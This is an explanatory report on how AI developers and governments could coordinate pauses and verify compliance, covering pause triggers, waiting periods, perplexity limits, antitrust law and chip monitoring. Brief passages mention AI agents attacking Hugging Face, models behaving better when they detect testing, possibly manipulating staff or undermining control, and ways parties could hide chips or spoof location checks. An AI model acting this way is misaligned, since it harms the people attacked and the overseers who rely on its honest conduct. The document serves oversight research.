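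Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, much as Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop the line by pulling a cord. The staff member would contact a duty officer, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the decision within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people and eventually the project's board. Some employees might abuse this power to sabotage the project, but without senior support they could stop a run only briefly.

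Stopping a company's rivals as well would mean losing far more than an hour's work, so a coordination plan should set a higher threshold for that. The plan also needs a reliable way to reach people. In 1959 the United States created a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one, and the State Department still holds drills that aim to deliver messages in under ten minutes.

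### An example of a one-page plan

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company or government has adopted it. It covers the day when a developer finds that its model can do most AI research unaided. The parties are three American developers (A, B and C) and a US government office. They have chosen an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the developers' models.

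| Part of the plan | What the parties agree to do |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The evaluator tests every new model before its developer uses it for research, and again each month. The test has 50 unpublished projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher two weeks. A model triggers the plan if it completes at least 30 in a day without human help. |
| Who may start it | The evaluator starts the plan when a model passes. Any employee of a developer can ask the evaluator for an immediate test. |
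| First calls | Within one hour, the evaluator calls the developer's chief executive and the government office. Within 24 hours, the office tells the other two developers that a model has passed, but not how it works. |
| First 72 hours | The developer stops using the model to make AI more capable and limits access to its weights. The evaluator repeats the test with 50 new projects and also tests the other developers' best models. All parties meet at hour 72. If the model failed the second test, the plan ends. |
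| Limits | For 60 days from the first test, no developer lets AI do research on making AI more capable unless a person approves each experiment. Safety research and sales of existing products continue. |
| Checks | The evaluator reads each developer's computing records every day. Employees can report violations to it in confidence. |
| Resuming | A developer submits a safety case, a written argument with evidence that its model is safe enough for this research. It can resume if five of seven independent experts accept the case, but not before day 30. |
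| Expiry | The plan ends on day 60 unless all three developers and the government office renew it. It ends earlier if the evaluator confirms that a developer has broken the limits and the others vote to leave. |

Several of these terms address problems players ran into. In Two Moonshots, nobody knew whether to believe the company's claim, so in this plan an evaluator tests the model. The parties set the limits in advance because rushed negotiations often failed in *Intelligence Rising*. Day 30 is there so that developers don't race to submit the first safety case.

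The requirement to test new models before using them closes a loophole. With monthly tests alone, A could finish a model the day after a test and use it for almost a month. If the model made research five times as fast, A would add about four months to its lead without breaking any rule. Someone playing A in a rehearsal would probably notice the loophole quickly.

### Where this plan would most likely fail

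The plan would probably fail at the trigger. A developer that wants to avoid a 60-day slowdown could give the evaluator a weaker model and hide its best one. With the same fivefold speed-up, 60 days of secret research would increase its lead by about eight months. If the evaluator caught it within a week, its lead would grow by only about one month, but the evaluator can check only the computers it knows about.

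An honest developer could also have trouble with the test. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 29% chance of completing at least 30 of the 50 projects by luck. Requiring the model to pass a second test cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 8%. But a model with a true success rate of 65%, which ought to trigger the plan, then has about a 34% chance of failing at least one of the two. AI's ability to do research may also improve gradually, with no obvious turning point. Each month, the developer could then plausibly argue that its model still needed people for the important parts.

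The first calls might make matters worse, because B and C learn from them that automating most AI research is possible and that A is ahead. In the 2013 model, learning about a close rival can make a team less careful. The plan applies limits to everyone to prevent this, but the limits work only if B and C believe that A is obeying them too.

The government might also defect. Some of RAND's players wanted to speed up American research after the news from China, and a real president might do the same. Chinese developers are not parties to the plan, so if they are about seven months behind, a 60-day slowdown could use up more than a quarter of the American lead. An administration that believes every month matters might tell A to carry on, and the evaluator could do little about it.

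Even if everyone obeys the limits, a developer that can't make a convincing safety case can wait until they expire on day 60. A later expiry date would give it more reason to do the safety work, but would also make companies less willing to sign. Planners could rehearse both versions, though players who lose nothing by signing may accept a longer slowdown than a real company would.

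## Agreements between companies

The one-page plan for three developers is invented, but researchers and company heads have proposed real agreements along similar lines. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out an early version in detail while at GovAI. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
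2. If a model fails, meaning that it has such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on sale, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
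5. Developers resume when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step is the one that changes a developer's incentives. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its rival and one of its models fails a safety test. If the company pauses alone for three months, it ends up a month behind. If the rival pauses too, the company keeps its two-month lead and has less reason to hide the result.

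But the rival has to pause only if its own models are "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing design, size, training data or computing power, and leave the definition to later research. A rival six months behind might have no similar model, so it could keep working and gain three months. Alaga and Schuett also leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail a test. The threshold should be high enough to make pauses rare, because they are so disruptive, but low enough that the test still catches dangerous models.

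Some of the preparation is mundane. Companies would need other work for their idle chips, and they should avoid promising release dates that a pause would force them to miss. They also couldn't let anyone download their frontier models, because a model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

### Four versions, from public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to carry out these steps:

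| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other developers | Who makes developers comply | Who decides when to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
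| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start because it needs no contract or law. It is also the weakest, since a single developer that doesn't take part could cause severe harm, and developers that run their own tests can choose tests their models will pass.

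A contract adds penalties, but a $1 billion penalty won't stop a company if staying ahead is worth $5 billion to it. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign such a contract. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

They found the mutual auditor especially promising, because every model would face the same tests and no company would evaluate its own models. The auditor would have enormous power, though, since a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread that power, but a company that was behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up. Testing can also be dangerous, because the auditor has to encourage a model to try to gain power to find out whether it will.

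A legal duty would also cover developers that refuse to sign anything. But it needs a legislature to act, and a law is harder to change than a contract when the tests go out of date.

In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that AGI companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing with that is easier than promising to stop work because a rival's model has failed.

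Three years later, frontier developers commonly take the first step and sometimes the second, but not the third. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, no agreement required Google or Anthropic to stop too. The closest thing to a mutual auditor is METR, formerly ARC Evals. Alaga and Schuett had named it as the only organisation able to do the job. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR also investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But METR can't order either company to pause, whether over its findings there or at the other company.

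### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had come to believe AI companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. He favoured checkpoints, where a company whose model reached a certain capability would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties before going further. NDTV Profit reports that he also suggested limiting the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies might evade such limits more easily than tests of behaviour.

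In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. An agency can extend the wait.
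5. The government can block the training or use of models that pass certain capability limits unless safeguards have improved to match.

The fourth principle is the most specific. How much the wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is than the older ones, which can go on helping in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take 120 days of research with the old model's help, and the new model makes research one and a half times as fast. If the company uses the new model immediately, it finishes in 80 days. With a 14-day wait, it does 14 days' work at the old speed and the other 106 days' work in 71 days, so it finishes after 85 days.

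| Wait before using the new model | Days to build the next model if the new one makes research 1.5 times as fast | Days if it makes research 10 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 12 |
| 14 days | 85 | 25 |
| 60 days | 100 | 66 |
| 90 days | 110 | 93 |

The wait therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research modestly, but a large effect if the speedup becomes enormous. If developing each model requires help from its predecessor, and that help is available only after the wait, a 90-day wait allows at most about four new models a year, however good they are. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

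The 14-day wait that Anthropic now applies to its own models is much weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic is six models away from losing control, the waits delay that loss by only 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. If the old models keep working during the waits and each new one makes research one and a half times as fast, the delay is only 28 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

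The table also suggests why Anthropic might not adopt the longer wait alone. If it waited 90 days and an equally fast rival didn't wait, it would lose 30 days on every model, compared with about five days if it waited 14. If a law made both wait, neither would lose time relative to the other. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. But as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing says his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

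A company could weaken the rule without breaking it by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's own version also exempts safety research, and work on making a model follow instructions better can make it better at research too. An agency would have to judge such cases.

Zvi doubts that the first two principles are strict enough, since the leading companies already test their models and a determined company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its main safety policy.

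### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

OpenAI prefers to limit capability. In its November 30 statement, it proposed that developers should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

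A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the next three tokens in a text are ones to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. To get the log-perplexity, we take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and drop the minus sign:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77.

The exponential of this number is the perplexity, about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

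OpenAI's scores on its main test have fallen unevenly since GPT-3.5, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

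This uncertainty is the best argument for limiting perplexity. The limit could stop developers before they reach an ability that nobody has thought to test for, whereas a test for bioweapons skills can find only those skills. It also covers progress from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to reason through problems step by step, which makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

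Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters using 19 downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the top score among downloadable models rose by 13.3. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would leave progress at about half its usual speed or faster. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into later training.

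Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. The first has a loss of 0.8 per token and the second 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it used OpenAI's test text and tokenizer.

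A limit would also give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the measure's lowest possible score, since no model can predict human writing perfectly. As models approach that score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so the thresholds would have to get closer together. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a number for the first threshold or a date.

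OpenAI says that before passing the first threshold, a developer should have to show that people can monitor what its model is doing. Monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. Monitors now often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki suggests that a successor to this method could be the milestone that lets developers continue.

### How the triggers compare

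| Proposal | What triggers it | What happens then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for a dangerous capability | Every developer pauses work on similar models |
| Amodei's fourth principle | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | The company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Capabilities pass a limit and safeguards haven't kept up | The government can block training or use |
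| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other tests reach an agreed level | Developers go no further until they can show sufficient safeguards |

Coordinated pausing starts only after someone finds a particular danger, so it interrupts work less often but depends on good tests. The waiting period requires no proof of danger, so it is harder to dispute, but a developer only has to wait for it to end. OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's fifth principle could hold developers back for years if safety research went badly, so companies would probably fight hardest over those two.

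The proposals could work together, since a waiting period would give evaluators time to run the tests that a threshold or a coordinated pause requires. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears. A waiting period alone can't do that, because nobody knows how many models it will take to reach that level.

### The White House accord

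President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

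The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly claimed to follow it and secretly didn't might get into trouble for misleading customers or investors, but the penalty would be for the false claim rather than the unsafe model. None of the reported terms specifies a capability or test result that would oblige a company to pause. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign.

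The accord could still help companies reach a stronger agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says the signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he thinks talks about perplexity could be part of this. Amodei welcomed the accord but still wants a law, because a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

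### Two promises that shrink the prize

Companies could also agree to make winning less important, which lowers the risk in nearly all the race models. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 charter. If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

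In the 2013 model, OpenAI's promise to help a rival works like a merger between the two leading teams, which gives the leader more time to be careful. It also makes losing less painful for OpenAI, which would have a part in the winning project. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. If two rivals qualified, OpenAI would have to choose one, and helping the weaker one might make the race closer. The rival would also have to accept the help and share its secrets with a former competitor.

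No other frontier developer appears to have made the same promise, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have acted on its own promise. In its November statement, OpenAI instead said it wants "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with shared safety standards, rather than a single winner. Such an ecosystem would also shrink the gap between winning and losing, but only if second place remains valuable after someone builds AGI.

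The windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, is meant to make winning the race less profitable. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020, measured such profits as a share of the world's economic output. For example, a company might promise half of its yearly profits above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). It would then give away $400 billion if it made $2 trillion in a year, and nothing if it made $1.2 trillion or less.

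A company can therefore sign cheaply today, and Bova and colleagues' model suggests that the promise could make a race safer. But the promise reduces only the financial prize, so a company or government that wants to control superintelligence, or to stop a rival from controlling it, has almost as much reason to race as before. A successful company could also move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, so the contract would have to cover the whole group.

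Such promises may not last, either. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025, long before any investor had reached it.

### What competition law allows

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint pause is such an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can be fined, their managers can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. European Union law has a similar ban.

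A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law assumes that competition serves the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. A pause to prevent a catastrophe has a stronger safety case than a ban on price competition, but a company's lawyers couldn't promise that a court would agree.

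Regulators have reason to distrust rivals that discuss technical standards in private. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that met to agree on a safety standard could similarly settle on a low one.

Some kinds of cooperation are much safer than others:

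- A company can pause on its own decision, publish its safety research, or obey a law that makes everyone pause. None of these requires an agreement with a rival.
- Companies can usually ask the government for a law together, because American courts protect joint lobbying.
- Common methods for testing models are fairly safe if any developer can use them and each decides for itself what to do with the results.
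- Agreeing when to train or release models is risky, because it directly limits what customers can buy.
- Discussing prices or secret launch plans, or refusing to deal with companies that won't sign, is riskier still.

A company should also be careful about announcing that it will pause if its rivals do, since regulators may see this as an invitation to collude.

Alaga and Schuett thought that separate contracts with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would probably avoid the problem, though they stressed that they weren't experts in competition law. This may be too optimistic. Apple signed separate contracts with five publishers when it entered the e-book market, and in 2013 an American court found that it had helped them fix prices. A mutual auditor has a much better purpose, but if every contract requires a company to pause when a rival's model fails, a court could still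 treat the contracts as a single agreement.

A government can remove doubt about whether such agreements are legal by exempting them from competition law. In 2020 the American government sponsored an agreement that let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic and protected them from competition claims. Officials took part in the meetings, which made it harder for companies to use them to fix prices. An AI exemption could work the same way, cover only pauses and safety tests, and expire after a few years unless renewed.

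In September Amodei asked for a limited exemption of this kind. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, or for a law, before working on safety, according to ABC News. They may both be right, because a company can invite evaluators in without consulting its rivals, but it can't safely agree with those rivals to limit the pace of progress without an exemption. As of the beginning of December 2026, the government did not appear to have granted one.

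Other laws can get in the way too. Zvi wants Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, but notes that rules on what a newly listed company may say restrict Anthropic until December 14. After that, it might still have to explain to investors why the scores weren't in its prospectus.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would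 let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

Amodei replied to Sacks that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups, so hurting them would hurt Anthropic. He also pointed out that the Californian law Anthropic supported exempts small companies. His November proposals contain some terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had obeyed every safety rule, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal one. An established company would usually prefer protection from lawsuits and a single national rule.

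Asking who would lose from each rule is more useful than guessing at motives. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leader, because it applies to significantly more capable models, which a company that is catching up might not have. Compulsory tests and evaluators would cost a small developer a larger share of its income than a large one. Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and on copying better models through distillation. These would protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals whether or not they made AI safer. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and also make AI safer, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad.

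Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block a model could favour the president's friends, or the companies where its staff hope to work next. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting developers appeal to a court would reduce this danger, but appeals take time, and an emergency rule has to work quickly.

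Other critics think the leading companies are asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The bill would be hard to call regulatory capture, since it would ban what the leading companies are racing to build. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and no agreement among American companies can determine what those states will do.

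## How each side could check the other

A party that secretly breaks an agreement benefits until it is caught, so whether the agreement lasts depends on how quickly the parties can detect cheating. Suppose two developers have agreed to be careful and expect to keep competing indefinitely. As in the basic prisoner's dilemma, each earns 3 per period while both keep the deal. A developer that cheats earns 4 per period until its rival finds out. After that, the deal collapses and both earn 2 per period.

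Let δ (delta) be the value of each period relative to the one before. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff a period later is worth 0.81. Keeping the deal is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If the rival takes k periods to find out, cheating is worth

4/(1 − δ) − 2δᵏ/(1 − δ).

A developer that cheats gets 4 − 2δᵏ, where 4 is what it would earn per period if it were never caught, and 2δᵏ accounts for the 2 per period it loses once it is caught. Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so the deal holds if detection takes at most six periods. For a less patient developer with δ = 0.8, the limit is three periods.

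Checks can work without being certain to catch a cheat. With δ = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of catching a cheat in each period is enough, because cheating and keeping the deal are then both worth 30. Three independent methods, each with a 4% chance per period, would together have a chance of about 11.5%, just over one in nine.

But the calculation assumes that a cheater can still be punished once caught. Suppose three periods of secret work are enough to win the race outright, and the winner gets 5 per period from then on. With δ = 0.9, cheating is worth about 47, compared with 30 for keeping the deal. Detection after four periods, which was quick enough in the earlier calculation, now comes too late. Detection after two would still deter cheating, because the cheater would get only about 24. Close to AGI, then, inspectors would have to detect a secret project before it finishes. If AI made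 research five times as fast, they would have to work five times as fast too.

### The main methods

| Method | What it reveals | Who checks | How a cheat could escape | Ready in late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | How a developer trains and uses its models | Outside researchers inside the company | Work at a site they don't know about | Yes, as pilots |
| Chip tracking | Who has the chips and where they are | Governments and chip makers | Smuggle chips, or hide old ones | Partly |
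| Satellites and power records | Cooling equipment and heavy, steady power use | Governments and electricity companies | Use small or disguised sites | Yes, for large sites that nobody has hidden |
| Inspections | The number of chips, their wiring and their records | Foreign or international inspectors | Use an undeclared site | Yes, if governments allow access |
| Network taps and power sensors | Data passing between chips, and the power they use | Devices that both sides have examined | Disguise the work or tamper with the device | No |
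| Checks built into chips | A chip's location and the programs it runs | Software that reads the chip's reports | Extract the chip's secret keys | Not securely enough to stop a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Inspectors or a foreign government | Keep the team small and loyal | Yes |
| Intelligence gathering | Messages, purchases and secret sites | Each state's own agencies | Keep better secrets | Yes |

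In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group most of these into six largely independent layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, though, a determined state could probably get around the layers that rely on chips and devices. The layers that rely on people need little preparation but may not work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

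Amodei called embedded evaluators (outsiders with lasting, employee-like access) the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while its developer uses it internally, and it may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

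Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check terms of an agreement that satellites can't. If companies agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, an evaluator could compare the date training ended with records of who first used the model, when, and why.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

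Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

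On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gives each assessor access to source code, training data and staff based on what its evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. A four-month study may find problems in a model, but a developer that wanted to break an agreement could wait until the study was over.

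This approach is modelled on banking, where regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic makes the comparison and admits that it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. There are also very few evaluators so far. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

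Legal powers don't guarantee success either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings open but hadn't made the bank fix the problems in time. An evaluator who finds a breach needs somebody to act on it, and the time that takes counts towards the detection delay.

METR has at least been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a weak survey of how people used the model. But under METR's earlier arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw without the public finding out.

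### Finding the chips

A government is unlikely to let foreign evaluators work in its military laboratories, so states would probably begin by checking each other's chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. They consider hidden chips the weakest point.

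New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

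Many chips are already in use, though. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total to specific data centres, although it looked only for large ones.

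Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

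Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state deliberately hid it. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. Inspectors might therefore have most of a year to find the smaller site but a month to find the larger one.

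*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Maintenance visits might reveal the site, and parties to a treaty could agree to place underwater microphones in likely areas. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to repair. It might also be easier to detect once it was running, but its construction would be easier to hide than construction at sea, because the builders could pass it off as mining work.

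A side that wanted to cheat could also spread its training across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as one site with 100,000, but each is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on the chips instead of looking for secret buildings.

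Checking roughly where a chip is could help. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device reply in its place. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location as only one of three things to verify, along with who is using the chips and what for.

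### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a data centre still has to work out whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One method is to account for all the chips' time. In 30 days, the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can show that permitted jobs used 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 chip-hours could supply only about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, far too few to reach 10^26.

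The operator might lie about the jobs, so inspectors would rerun a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 declared jobs were false, rerunning 60 would give a better than 95% chance of catching at least one. If the jobs were of similar size, this would add about 6% to the total computing. But both sides would need to trust the computers used for the reruns, and the inspectors would have to tell a false declaration from the small differences that can arise when chips repeat a calculation. Baker and colleagues also want tests for programs designed to fool this kind of check.

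Network taps would give inspectors more data to check the declarations against. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips for later verification, but the design is still schematic. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, it should in principle be possible to build a monitoring system from ordinary components and add it to existing data centres. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure it was wired correctly.

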